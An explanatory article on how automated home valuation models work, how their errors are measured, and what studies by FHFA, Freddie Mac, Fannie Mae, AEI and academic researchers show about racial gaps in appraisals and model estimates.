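# Testing automated home valuation models for racial patterns in their errors

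## How automated valuation works and how its errors are measured

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates a property's value from data, without an appraiser's judgment. In the United States, mortgage lenders use AVMs to set or check the value of the home that secures a loan. Property websites publish AVM estimates, and tax assessors use similar models to work out tax bills. *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023) traces statistical models of land value back to at least 1922 and models of home value to the 1970s. Companies began selling them widely in the late 1980s, as computing got cheaper and property data became easier to obtain. The legal definition in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) covers only models that mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage securities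 use to value a borrower's main home.

Researchers test these models by race because human appraisals have a record of racial gaps and because so much family wealth is in houses. Home equity makes up nearly 60% of the net worth of Black and Hispanic households, compared with 43% for white households, according to Brown and Engler. A model that never receives the owner's race might be expected to do better than an appraiser who meets the owner, but it also relies on decades of prices from a segregated housing market. Which matters more depends partly on the model's inputs and partly on how the tester defines an error.

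### From property records to a value

An automated valuation model predicts the sale price of one home on one date. Its most important input is the sale prices of other homes. According to Brown and Engler, developers also use ownership records, parcel boundaries, tax assessments, past mortgages and foreclosures, listing data from estate agents' databases, and facts about the neighborhood.

The simplest way for a program to value a house is to look for comparable sales, as an appraiser would. For a hypothetical 40-year-old house with 1,500 square feet and two bathrooms, it might find three nearby.

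- A house of the same size sold six months ago for $290,000. Local prices have risen 2% since, so the program adjusts it to $295,800.
- A house 100 square feet larger sold last month for $312,000. At $120 a square foot, the program takes off $12,000 and gets $300,000.
- A house 100 square feet smaller sold last month for $285,000. Adding $12,000 gives $297,000.

The valuation is the average of the adjusted prices, $297,600. A real program would give the closest match more weight, and the result depends largely on which sales count as comparable.

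A regression drops the hunt for matches and uses every sale in the area at once. Economists call this a hedonic model: it treats a home's price as the sum of what buyers pay for each of its features. The developer picks a formula, and the computer finds the dollar amounts that make the squared gaps between the formula's predictions and the actual sale prices as small as possible. The result might be

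price = $60,000 + $120 × square feet + $15,000 × bathrooms − $500 × years of age + a neighborhood amount.

If homes in this neighborhood sell for $45,000 more than their other features would predict, the formula values the example house at $295,000. It would value an identical house at $205,000 in a neighborhood where homes sell for $45,000 less than predicted.

A straight-line formula is limited because it adds the same $15,000 for a second bathroom everywhere. Tree-based machine learning lets that amount vary by district. A decision tree sorts past sales into small groups with a series of yes-or-no tests (larger than 1,400 square feet? built before 1990? west of a certain longitude?), then values a new home at the average price of its group. One tree is crude, so developers combine hundreds, often by gradient boosting. In this method, the program starts with a single guess for every home,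 say the area average of $250,000, and builds a small tree to predict how far off that guess is. If homes like the invented home sold for $40,000 above the guess, the program adds a fraction of the gap, perhaps a tenth, and the estimate becomes $254,000. Then it builds another tree on the errors that remain. After several hundred rounds, the estimate settles near what such homes sell for, but it can no longer be explained by a short list of dollar amounts.

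Vendors seldom disclose which methods they use. Brown and Engler report that the first models used regression, that later ones used random forests (averages of many separate decision trees), gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, and that there is evidence the complex methods are more accurate. Many products now blend several models. Others run a "cascade", which compares the estimates of several AVMs and picks one with higher statistical confidence. Index models adjust a home's last sale price for the change in local prices since that sale. Freddie Mac added machine learning to its models in 2018 and Fannie Mae did so in 2020, according to *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Both are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

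These methods have mostly lacked information about the inside of the house. Freddie Mac tells lenders in its *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data through the LPA Feedback Certificate* (2023) that it builds its AVM, Home Value Explorer, on the assumption that a property is in average condition and about as easy to sell as any other. Some vendors now use images to fill the gap. *AI in Property Valuation* (Engler and Brown, 2023) describes software that scans photographs for water damage or a failing roof, and one supplier of aerial images sharp enough to count roof tiles.

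### Who uses the models, and for what

An appraisal is a person's opinion of a home's value. The appraiser uses judgment to choose comparable sales, adjust them for differences and reconcile the results into one figure. An appraisal generally costs the homebuyer $350 to $600 and can take more than a week, GAO found, while a model takes seconds and costs the buyer little. An appraiser valuing a home for a purchase also typically knows the contract price, which AVMs do not use.

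Appraisals are still the main way to value homes for purchase loans. The Federal Housing Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs require one for new purchase loans under their programs, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require one for most of the loans they buy. But the exceptions have grown. In 2019 federal regulators raised the value above which a human appraiser is mandatory to $400,000, and Engler and Brown say around 70% of homes fell below that threshold. Because most lenders want to be able to sell their loans, the rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have usually mattered more than the federal threshold. Their main exception is the appraisal waiver.

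Under the appraisal waiver program described in Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2025), the lender submits a value for the home, which is the contract price for a purchase and the lender's or borrower's own estimate for a refinancing. Fannie Mae checks the loan using its database of millions of past appraisals and its own analytics, and if the risk looks low enough, it offers to accept the submitted value without an appraisal. GAO confirms that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both use their AVMs in deciding when to make such offers. The model therefore helps decide whether to waive an appraisal, and its estimate need not become the official value of the home. Fannie Mae limits waivers on ordinary purchases to loans of up to 90% of the home's value, and excludes homes priced at $1 million or more, buildings with two to four units, and manufactured homes. A lender with reason to doubt the value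 must order an appraisal even if Fannie Mae offers a waiver.

The economists Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu found that fewer than 10% of the two companies' loans had appraisal waivers in early 2019, and more than 30% did by mid-2021. The Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) reports the most recent count, which comes from the American Enterprise Institute's AEI Housing Center. In March 2026, 28% of loans had a waiver, down from a peak of nearly 50% during the 2021 refinancing boom. The share was about half for refinancings in which the owner takes out no cash. The Appraisal Institute is the appraisers' trade body.

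For purchase loans, by contrast, waivers covered 19.9% of Freddie Mac's loans and 11.4% of Fannie Mae's in February 2026, while traditional appraisals covered 77.6% and 85.7%, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Residential Appraisals in 2026* (2026). The growth in waivers is coming from riskier loans. After Fannie Mae extended waiver eligibility in early 2025 to some purchase loans for 80% to 90% of the home's value, the waiver share among them rose from about 2% to about 9% in a year.

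Lenders most often rely on a model's estimate alone for home equity loans and credit lines, which owners take out against a home they already have. Often no appraiser visits the home. The Mortgage Bankers Association's annual study of home equity lenders, MBA (2025), found that lenders used an AVM for 47% of the loans they made in 2024 and a desktop valuation, in which a person values the home without visiting it, for 26%.

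Federal policy is pushing toward wider use of automated valuation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says a March 2026 executive order directs bank regulators to modernize appraisal rules, such as by "expanding alternative valuation models". But the order's text, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026), only tells agencies to "consider, as appropriate" such changes. Lenders also have practical reasons to use it. McNamara's *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (2026) reported that two lenders were relying on appraisal waivers to avoid higher fees and delays as a new appraisal reporting format, mandatory from November 2, reduced an aging pool of appraisers.

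Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also use their AVMs to check human appraisals, and Fannie Mae uses its own to price foreclosed homes and to decide when a borrower can stop paying for mortgage insurance. The public mostly encounters AVMs on websites. Zillow, whose estimate is called the Zestimate, counted an average of 198 million visitors a month in 2022.

### Measuring the error

Nearly all testers judge a valuation against the price at which the home later sold. The signed error is the valuation minus the sale price, divided by the sale price. A home valued at $270,000 that sells for $300,000 has a signed error of −10%, an undervaluation. Property-tax researchers usually work with the valuation ratio, which is the signed error plus 1, or 0.90 in this example. The absolute error ignores direction, so it would be 10% whether the home was valued at $270,000 or $330,000.

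These two measures can give opposite impressions of the same model. In the invented tracts below, every home sold for $200,000.

| Tract | Valuations of two homes | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $240,000 and $160,000 | 0% | 20% |
| B | $160,000 and $160,000 | −20% | 20% |
| C | $200,000 and $200,000 | 0% | 0% |

In tract A the errors are +20% and −20%, which average to zero even though both valuations are far off. The average signed error therefore doesn't distinguish A from C, and the average absolute error doesn't distinguish A from B, where the model undervalues every home. Several disputes about race and AVMs arise because one side reports signed errors and the other reports absolute errors.

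Measuring errors in dollars can also lead to a different conclusion than measuring them in percentages. An error of $20,000 is 10% of the value of a $200,000 home but 2.5% of the value of an $800,000 one. If homes in Black neighborhoods are cheaper on average, the model will tend to look more accurate there in dollars and less accurate in percentages.

Vendors usually report a median error. Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained* describes ranking homes from the most accurate estimate to the least and taking the error of the middle one. The errors are absolute, so the median doesn't show whether estimates tend to be too high or too low. It also doesn't show how large the errors are in the less accurate half. For example, five homes with absolute errors of 1%, 2%, 4%, 15% and 40% have a median error of 4% and a mean error of 12.4%.

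For the same five homes, three of the valuations, or 60%, are within 10% of the sale price. Lenders like this measure because it shows how often the model is close enough to use. Brown and Engler cite tests by the credit-rating agency Fitch in which seven vendors' models came within 10% for at least 95% of homes. A single national figure doesn't show whether the remaining homes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few places, but a tester could compute the share separately for each kind of neighborhood.

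These figures also depend on which homes are in the test. Zillow's median error in August 2026 was 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it, according to company figures quoted in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, a guide by Firks, an Illinois estate agent. A listing gives the model fresh information, often including an asking price, so the off-market figure is probably the better guide to the error an owner seeking a home equity loan will face. One company told GAO that its models cannot value about 15% of US properties because they lack data. HouseCanary, a vendor, has said that an AVM alone is appropriate for only 40% of homes, Brown and Engler note. Homes without a valuation are left out of a model's error statistics, so its published accuracy can improve when more homes go unvalued.

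A vendor cannot know the error on a home that has not sold yet, so it supplies a confidence score as a forecast of that error. Most scores come from the forecast standard deviation, or FSD, which is the expected spread of later sale prices around the valuation, as a proportion of the valuation. Clear Capital's *FSD (forecast standard deviation)* gives the example of a home valued at $100,000 with an FSD of 0.1, which has a 68.3% chance of really being worth between $90,000 and $110,000. Vendors then convert the FSD into a score that is easier to read. In HouseCanary's *How are confidence scores and forecast standard deviation values related*, the score is 1 minus the FSD, so an FSD of 0.12 becomes 88%. This score means there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the sale price lands within 12% of the valuation, not an 88% chance that the valuation is right.

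Companies also define confidence labels differently. Freddie Mac calls confidence high when the FSD is 0.13 or less, medium up to 0.20 and low up to 0.40. HouseCanary calls it high when its score is above 85%, which means an FSD below 0.15. A valuation with an FSD of 0.14 is therefore medium confidence by Freddie Mac's definition and high by HouseCanary's. MBA NewsLink reported that in 2025 MISMO, the mortgage industry's standards body, asked for comments on a common score. Even a high-confidence valuation can be far from the sale price. At an FSD of 0.13, a $300,000 valuation has a range of $261,000 to $339,000, and nearly a third of sales should fall outside that range.

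A lender can check whether a model's confidence scores reflect its accuracy. *Metrics Matter*, a 2005 article by Gordon, then Freddie Mac's director of collateral modeling, describes the test. The lender runs the model on sales too recent to appear in public records, so that the model can't have already used their prices. The lender then counts how many sale prices fall within one forecast standard deviation (FSD) of the valuation. About 68% should, and about 80% should fall within 1.28 FSDs. Gordon warned that some vendors based their scores on other things, such as the number of nearby sales, and that these scores did not correspond precisely to accuracy. The same test works for any group of neighborhoods. If 68% of prices fall within one FSD in white areas but 55% do in Black areas, the model is overconfident in the Black areas, whatever its average error.

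### Who pays for an error

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 for a home, with 10% down, and the lender will lend 90% of the price or the valuation, whichever is lower. If the valuation comes in at $270,000, the loan shrinks from $270,000 to $243,000, and the buyer needs $57,000 in cash instead of the planned $30,000. If the buyer can't find the extra money, the seller cuts the price or the sale collapses. Brown and Engler add that a low price can then reduce later valuations of nearby homes.

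Modest undervaluations have large effects on how much a homeowner can borrow. If a lender allows total debt of up to 80% of a home's value, an owner who owes $200,000 on a $300,000 home can borrow another $40,000 with an accurate valuation. If the valuation is 10% too low, the owner can borrow only $16,000. For the same reason, an undervaluation can prevent an owner from refinancing at a lower interest rate.

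Overvaluation hurts different people. With a valuation 20% too high, the same owner can borrow $88,000, bringing the debt to $288,000 on a home that would sell for $300,000 before agents' commission. If the owner loses a job and has to sell, the proceeds may not repay the loan. A buyer can also overpay because the valuation did not show that the price was too high. Brown and Engler judge that overvaluation is usually less harmful to individuals. That seems right for sellers, but it is less reassuring for buyers and borrowers, who may well live in, or be moving into, the same neighborhoods. For property taxes, the interests are reversed, because a high valuation raises the owner's bill.

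Errors have different effects when a model's estimate is used to decide whether to waive an appraisal. If the estimate is well below the submitted price, the borrower presumably gets no waiver offer and has to pay for an appraisal and wait for it. If the estimate is too high, an inflated price could go through without a person checking it.

### How race gets into a model that never receives it

Developers do not give AVMs the race of buyers or sellers. Most sales records do not contain it either, so testers usually group homes by the neighborhood's racial composition. The common unit is the census tract, an area the Census Bureau draws to hold roughly 4,000 people. A majority-Black tract is one where more than half the residents are Black, though studies differ on whether to count Black residents who are also Hispanic or who report more than one race. The label applies to every home in the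 tract, including those with white owners.

Errors can differ between tracts because some tracts have few recent sales. In those tracts, a valuation model must rely on older or more distant sales, and a tree-based model averages over a wider area. Estimates will tend to be too high if the distant sales come from a richer district nearby, and too low if they come from a poorer one. Zillow warns that its estimates are less accurate in neighborhoods without many recent transactions. Consumer advocates told GAO that homes in urban and rural areas can be harder to value because they are often older, less alike and short of comparable sales. Where this is more true of Black neighborhoods than white ones, absolute errors will be larger in the Black neighborhoods, even if the model includes no racial variable.

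When a model lacks data on condition, a street with a wide mix of conditions will look overvalued by mean signed error even if the model gets the average price right. Suppose two houses on one street have identical records, but one has been renovated and sells for $350,000, while the other has a bad roof and sells for $250,000. A model that assumes average condition values both at $300,000. The total is correct, but the errors are −14% on the renovated house and +20% on the run-down one, so the mean signed error is about +3%. Where houses are generally in worse repair than their records suggest, perhaps because owners have had less money or less access to credit for repairs, the model does overvalue them.

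Location and past prices are harder to deal with because a model cannot work without them. In the earlier regression, the neighborhood amount of plus or minus $45,000 covered everything that makes buyers pay more or less for the same house in a different place, including schools, parks, commuting time, crime and any reluctance to live among Black neighbors. The model cannot separate these effects, so the neighborhood amount is a proxy, an input that is not race but carries information about it. Deleting it would achieve little, because a tree-based model can piece together much of the same information from map coordinates, old tax assessments, lot sizes and the home's last sale price.

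Some of that information reflects real differences in what a home offers, and some, as both GAO and Engler and Brown point out, comes from past discrimination that still lowers prices. A test against sale prices cannot detect the effect of that discrimination. Suppose one house sells for $295,000 in a white tract and an identical house sells for $205,000 in a Black tract, only because of who lives nearby. A model that predicts both prices exactly has a signed error of zero in each tract.

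## Human appraisals and model estimates compared

Researchers looking for racial gaps in human appraisals tend to start by counting how often homes get a low appraisal, meaning one below the contract price that the buyer and seller have already agreed on.

The largest count of low appraisals comes from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and publishes statistics on the appraisals that lenders send them. It covers 27.7 million purchase appraisals from 2013 through 2023. FHFA's *Have Property Valuation Inequalities Diminished in Black and Hispanic/Latino Neighborhoods?* reports that 8.1% of appraisals were low in majority-white census tracts, compared with 13.9% in majority-Black tracts and 16.1% in majority-Latino tracts. About 1.0 million of the appraisals were in majority-Black tracts and 1.5 million in majority-Latino tracts, so chance does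 not plausibly explain the gap.

Freddie Mac (2021) had found much the same in 12 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2020. Appraisals were low for 12.5% of homes in Black tracts and 7.4% in white tracts, and Money reported a rate of 15.4% in Latino tracts. The two counts share many appraisals, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Freddie Mac also found statistically significant gaps for a large portion of the appraisers who worked in both white and minority areas, so a few bad appraisers were not responsible for the pattern.

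These raw rates do not account for differences in the homes, the buyers or the local market. FHFA's figures also exclude government-insured loans, which many Black buyers use, and homes bought without a mortgage.

### Why so few appraisals fall below the contract price

If appraisers estimated values without knowing the contract price, roughly half their figures would fall below it and almost none would match it to the dollar. In FHFA's data, 25.9% of appraisals equal the contract price, 64.8% are above it and only 9.2% are below.

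Appraisers know the contract price. Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, found that 99.9% of appraisers reported reviewing the sales contract. They also have reasons to support that price. An appraisal above it doesn't change the loan, but one below it can make the sale fall through, which is bad for the buyer, the seller, the agents and the lender who hired the appraiser. According to FHFA's *Exploring Appraisal Bias Using UAD Aggregate Statistics*, this biases appraisers toward meeting or exceeding the contract price.

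Comparable sales usually leave an appraiser room to match the agreed price. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $300,000 and nearby sales would support anything from $285,000 to $305,000. An appraiser can defend $300,000 and has little to gain by choosing $295,000. Appraisals mostly come in low when the sales don't seem to support the agreed price, or when the appraiser is unwilling to go to the high end of the range to reach it.

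How far appraisers will raise a valuation to support a price depends on the period. Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*, studied New Century, a large subprime lender that failed in 2007. Only about 2% of its 576,416 applications for purchase loans had a low appraisal. The rate of low appraisals is therefore a poor measure of appraisers' accuracy. It measures how often they refused to support a price, and a racial gap in it could come from the appraiser's judgment or from the price.

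### Whether anything but bias could produce the gap

Goldstein and Squires argued in an October 2026 newspaper column, *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever*, that without racial or ethnic bias there is no reason for low appraisals to be more common in minority areas. They wrote that differences should be random and small.

A home with a contract price of $300,000 might be appraised at $280,000 for several reasons. The appraiser may have undervalued it because of who lives there, or the buyer may have bid too much. The seller may have agreed to pay $15,000 of the buyer's closing costs and raised the price to cover it, in which case the home itself is selling for $285,000. Or the only recent sales nearby may be of smaller, older houses, leaving the appraiser no evidence for a higher figure. In the federal data, all of these cases appear as the same low appraisal.

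The year 2021 gives a rough test of how much market conditions affect low appraisals, because house prices were rising unusually fast and contract prices outpaced the past sales that appraisers rely on. FHFA's figures for that year show low appraisals at 15.2% nationally and 13.4% in white tracts, and the latter matches the rate in majority-Black tracts from 2013 to mid-2021. Prejudice against white neighborhoods is not a plausible explanation for their 2021 rate, so market conditions can evidently move the rate by as much as the racial gap. The gap remained in 2021, however, with a rate of 23.3% in tracts where more than 80% of residents belonged to minority groups.

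A shortage of comparable sales is a less convincing explanation on its own. Poor evidence should produce more appraisals well above the contract price as well as more well below it. But Goldstein and Squires point out that appraisals above the price are more common in white areas. That looks like a shift of the whole distribution, which requires either lower valuations or higher contract prices in minority areas. Freddie Mac tested several possible explanations, including the distance to comparable sales, the spread of their prices and systematic overpayment by minority buyers, and concluded that they explained only a modest part of the gap.

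Jackson, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, made a more thorough attempt. Jackson used the more than 10 million single-family purchase appraisals that lenders submitted to Fannie Mae from mid-2018 through 2020, matched to federal mortgage records that give the borrower's race. Even after Jackson subtracted any seller concession from the contract price, the raw rate of low appraisals was more than five percentage points higher in majority-minority tracts than in majority-white ones.

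Jackson then compared similar homes in the same metropolitan area and quarter, using 61 property characteristics and controls for the rival explanations. Income, age and the share of buyers with Federal Housing Administration (FHA) loans served as proxies for inexperienced bidding, because FHA borrowers are more often first-time buyers. Housing turnover and whether the state keeps sale prices private served as proxies for the supply of good comparable sales. The gap fell to 1.7 points, about a third of its raw size. Low appraisals were more common where more buyers used FHA loans and where sale prices were private, which fits the rival explanations.

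The remaining 1.7 points could be bias or something Jackson could not measure. That figure could also understate any bias, because income and FHA use are closely related to race, and controlling for them may remove part of the bias the test is meant to detect.

The results for individual borrowers fit a simple story of prejudice less well. Among buyers in the same tract, Black, Latino and Asian buyers were on average less likely than white buyers to receive a low appraisal. Black and Latino buyers did worse than white buyers only in majority-minority tracts. Buying in such a tract adds an estimated 1.3 percentage points to a white buyer's risk of a low appraisal and roughly one point more to a Black or Latino buyer's. Since about 13% of appraisals in those tracts are low, the extra point raises the risk by less than a tenth, which doesn't support the claim in Jackson's introduction that minority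 borrowers there are "nearly twice as likely" to get a low appraisal. Minority appraisers were also more likely than white appraisers to give low appraisals, especially to Black and Latino buyers. Jackson warns against reading any of these disparities as proof of discrimination.

Goldstein and Squires also argue that misvaluation fell sharply once the Biden administration set up a task force on appraisal bias in June 2021. FHFA compared the years before the task force with the period from spring 2022, after the task force published its plan, through the end of 2023. The gap between Black and white tracts narrowed from 6.0 points to 3.8, and the gap between Latino and white tracts narrowed from 8.3 to 5.1. But part of the change came from an increase in low appraisals in white tracts, and low appraisals were slightly more common nationally in the later period. Mortgage rates also roughly doubled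 during 2022, which cooled bidding everywhere. FHFA says more analysis is needed to establish a cause, and it has released no annual figures past 2023 that would show whether the improvement lasted.

Bias may well produce some of the gap, but it is not the only possible cause, and its share cannot be determined from the public data. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, urged FHFA to add seller concessions, first-time buyer status and loan-to-value ratios to its appraisal-level data, according to MReport, a mortgage trade publication. These additions would help test the rival explanations directly.

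### Fannie Mae's comparison of appraisals with two models

Refinancing appraisals avoid the problem of the contract price because there is no sale. The appraiser also typically meets the owner, which gives the owner's race a clearer way to influence the valuation. Finding a benchmark for these appraisals is difficult, and researchers have mostly used AVMs.

Williamson and Palim (2022), in *Appraising the Appraisal*, compared about 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with estimates from two models for Fannie Mae. They subtracted the model's value from each appraisal and divided the result by the model's value. The first model chooses comparable sales and adjusts them, roughly as an appraiser would, and the second uses machine learning. The table gives the median difference from each model and the share of appraisals at least 10% above or below the model's value.

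| Owner and neighborhood | Appraisals | Median, first model | Median, second model | At least 10% above | At least 10% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black owner, majority-Black | 34,193 | −0.25% | −0.63% | 13% | 14% |
| White owner, majority-Black | 20,548 | +1.84% | +0.63% | 23% | 12% |
| Black owner, majority-white | 55,479 | −0.58% | −0.39% | 10% | 12% |
| White owner, majority-white | 1,653,792 | +0.42% | +0.65% | 16% | 12% |

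The typical Black owner received an appraisal slightly below the model's value, and the typical white owner received one slightly above it. In majority-white neighborhoods, this gap was about one percentage point with either model. In majority-Black neighborhoods, it was 2.1 points with the first model and 1.3 with the second, so the choice of model accounts for a substantial part of the largest gap.

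Large undervaluations were about equally common for all owners, but large overvaluations were much more common for white owners, especially in Black neighborhoods. News reports describe a different pattern, in which appraisers undervalue Black families' homes. The comparison also depends on the error measure. In majority-Black neighborhoods, 35% of white owners' appraisals and 27% of Black owners' differed from the model's value by at least 10% in either direction. White owners' appraisals were therefore worse by absolute error, even though they were more favorable by signed error.

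Williamson and Palim used Fannie Mae's appraisal review software to examine why some appraisals were too high. For white owners in Black neighborhoods, the most common specific reason was that the appraiser had used comparable sales from farther away when suitable ones were closer. This accounted for 16.5% of their overvalued appraisals, compared with 8.6% for Black owners in Black neighborhoods. The pattern would arise if appraisers took comparable sales from richer areas when the owner was white but used nearby sales when the owner was Black.

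Gentrification could produce it too. If white owners have more often bought and renovated houses in a changing neighborhood, the better comparison for one of those houses may be a renovated house half a mile away, and a model with poor information about renovations will undervalue it. Williamson and Palim name gentrification as a possible explanation they had not yet tested. They call their results indicative of possible bias but not conclusive, which seems right.

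### What AEI removed and added back

AEI had compared appraisals with model values a year earlier and drawn a more reassuring conclusion, but its figures are often misunderstood. *Automated valuation models may eliminate racial bias in appraisals* (National Mortgage News, 2021) reported that automated valuations "with race and location removed" gave a Black-white gap of −0.7% for refinancings, and that the gap widened to −2.3% when AEI added those characteristics back in. A reader would conclude that AEI had built AVMs with and without race, and that the one without it was fairer.

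AEI did nothing of the kind. Pinto and Peter (2021), in *How Common Is Appraiser Racial Bias?*, used 243,370 refinance loans from 2018 and 2019, of which 30,435 went to Black borrowers. They were trying to explain the property value recorded for each loan, which usually came from a human appraiser. Their main regression had this form, with a coefficient for each item on the right:

log of recorded value = AVM value + month of loan + census tract + Black borrower

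The coefficient on the last item is the gap of −0.7%. It means that a Black borrower's home received a value 0.7% lower than a white borrower's home in the same tract with the same AVM value. For the other figure, they changed one part:

log of recorded value = floor area, lot size and year built + month of loan + census tract + Black borrower

This gives −2.3%. Pinto and Peter replaced the AVM value with a short list of house characteristics. Both regressions included the borrower's race and the census tract. Neither number measures the racial gap in an AVM's own valuations, so they can't show that AVMs would eliminate bias.

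The gap is wider without the AVM value because that value contains more information than floor area, lot size and year built. If one of two houses of the same size and age in a tract backs onto a highway and sold cheaply last time, the AVM will probably value it lower, but those three facts do not capture the difference. If Black owners more often own houses like that one, the −2.3% includes a real difference between the homes. But if the AVM undervalues Black owners' homes for a less legitimate reason, including its value in the regression hides that undervaluation. The −2.3% therefore probably overstates appraiser bias, while the −0.7% may understate it.

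Pinto and Peter's best argument that appraisers are not responsible comes from purchase loans. The same two regressions gave gaps of −0.8% and −2.4% for purchases, almost identical to the refinancing figures. If face-to-face prejudice caused the gaps, they should be larger for refinancings, because in a purchase the appraiser seldom meets the buyer and the contract price leaves the appraiser much less freedom. Pinto and Peter also compared about 2,600 pairs of nearly identical homes, typically 200 feet apart, whose owners were of different races. The gap was −0.4% for refinancings and zero for purchases, and neither was statistically significant.

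Some of their other checks are weaker. They found a gap of −0.5% for loans with appraisal waivers and −0.8% for loans with appraisals, and treated the waiver values as computer-generated. But under Fannie Mae's current program, the lender submits that value. In another check, the gap became +0.4% when they controlled for the borrower's income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio. The appraisal is part of that ratio, though. A $200,000 loan is 80% of a $250,000 valuation and 83% of a $240,000 one, so comparing only borrowers with similar ratios removes some of the difference the test should detect. Jackson left the ratio out of the main analysis of loan denials for this reason.

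Pinto and Peter also restricted the regressions to homes built from 2000 to 2019 and worth between $100,000 and $1 million. That leaves out the old and cheap houses in city neighborhoods that are hardest to value, where one might most expect bias. The paper's conclusion that appraiser bias is "uncommon and not systemic" is a reasonable reading of the averages for newer suburban-style homes, but it is too broad for appraisals generally.

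### When the model shares the appraisers' errors

Both Fannie Mae and AEI treated the AVM as neutral. Williamson and Palim used the phrase "neutral benchmarks", but they also say that Fannie Mae built its models using a database of more than 54 million appraisals. If appraisers have tended to undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods, a model trained on their figures may well repeat the error, in which case comparing the two will not reveal it.

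Comparing an appraisal with a model's estimate measures only the difference between the appraiser's error and the model's. Suppose a home would sell for $300,000 and an appraiser values it at $285,000, an error of −5%. If the model also estimates $285,000, the measured gap is zero. If it estimates $291,000, the gap is about −2%.

A model's errors can also make an accurate appraiser look biased. If the model overvalues run-down houses because it lacks data on their condition, an appraiser who notices a bad roof and values the house correctly will arrive at a lower figure than the model.

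Comparing Black and white owners within the same neighborhood somewhat reduces the effect of model errors, because an error that the model makes for the whole neighborhood affects both groups and mostly cancels out. Fannie Mae's finding that white owners got higher appraisals than Black owners in the same type of neighborhood is therefore more reliable than its finding that appraisals in Black neighborhoods were close to the models' values. But "majority-Black neighborhood" is a broad category, and the white and Black owners in it may live in different neighborhoods. Six Southern states accounted for 40.5% of white owners in majority-Black neighborhoods and 49.2% of those owners' overvalued homes.

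Ambrose and colleagues tried to correct for errors in the AVM values they used as a benchmark for appraisals. They studied more than 220,000 New Century refinancings from 2000 to 2007, with AVM values from an outside vendor. After controlling for ZIP code, year, property type and the individual appraiser, they found that the ratio of appraisal to AVM value was 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for white owners, and 0.7 points lower for Latino owners. In a separate set of purchase loans, AVM values were about 2% below the actual price for homes that Black buyers bought. They used the relationship between AVM values and prices in these loans to predict what each refinanced home would have sold for. When they compared the appraisals with these predictions, the gap grew to 3.6 points for Black owners and 2.0 for Latino owners.

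This is good evidence that the benchmark matters, but the size of the corrected gap is somewhat doubtful. For Latino buyers, the AVM estimate was slightly above the purchase price. Correcting for that should have shrunk the gap for Latino owners, but the gap nearly tripled, so something other than the racial adjustment must be responsible. A likely cause is that the correction also changes how predicted prices rise with AVM values, which can alter the results for cheap homes relative to expensive ones, regardless of who owns them. The method also assumes that the purchase price is the home's true value, which researchers dispute. If Black buyers paid 2% too much, the AVM was right and the correction introduced an error.

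The findings have also changed between drafts. Public Citizen's *Study finds borrower race does not affect appraiser valuation* reproduced the abstract of an early version, in which Ambrose and colleagues saw no large, systematic differences. By 2022 they had broadened the sample and changed how they inferred appraisers' race from their names. Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues' undated summary of a later version, *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Mortgage Collateral Valuation?*, puts the gaps for minority owners at 1.8 to 4.2 points. For the average home in their data, appraised at $278,000, the uncorrected 2022 estimate would reduce a Black owner's borrowing power by about $1,800, and the later one by about $8,740. Both estimates use the same loans, and most of the difference between them comes from the benchmark.

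The finding that Black owners received about the same discount from Black appraisers as from white ones has held up across the later versions. If appraisers are biased, hiring more Black appraisers would not be enough to fix the bias. The result is equally consistent with real differences between the homes that neither the AVM nor the controls account for.

Researchers can test for bias without a model by having two appraisers value the same house and changing only the apparent owner. *Faulty Foundations*, by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a fair-lending group, describes seven such tests in Baltimore homes belonging to interracial couples. One appraiser met only the Black partner and another met only the white partner, with the decor changed to match. Both appraisers value the same house, so its condition and location can't explain a difference. Two appraisers can still disagree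 by chance, though, and seven tests in one city are far too few to estimate how often bias occurs.

### What a model could change for borrowers

Replacing appraisers with AVMs might raise the valuations of Black owners' homes only slightly. Based on the medians in Fannie Mae's study, switching to its first model would have raised the valuation of a typical Black owner's home in a majority-Black neighborhood by $572 and lowered that of a typical white owner's home there by $3,955. Most of the narrowing of the racial gap would have come from white owners losing an error in their favor.

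These averages are also far smaller than the gaps in the cases that drew public attention to the problem. In four news reports that Pinto and Peter reviewed, the disputed appraisal was about 25% lower than another one for the same home. An average gap of 0.7% doesn't rule out such cases. If one Black owner in 36 received a valuation 25% too low and the rest received accurate ones, the average would be −0.7%. Pinto and Peter also compared medians, which a few extreme cases would barely affect, and again found a gap of −0.7%. That suggests a small difference spread over many homes, but there could still be some very bad appraisals as well.

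Ambrose and colleagues studied 4,634 appraisers who had valued homes for both Black and white owners. After their correction, 208 appraisers valued Black owners' homes at least 30 points lower than white owners' homes, relative to predicted prices, and 104 valued them at least 30 points higher. Many of these appraisers had done only a few appraisals, so a lot of this is noise, but noise alone should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction.

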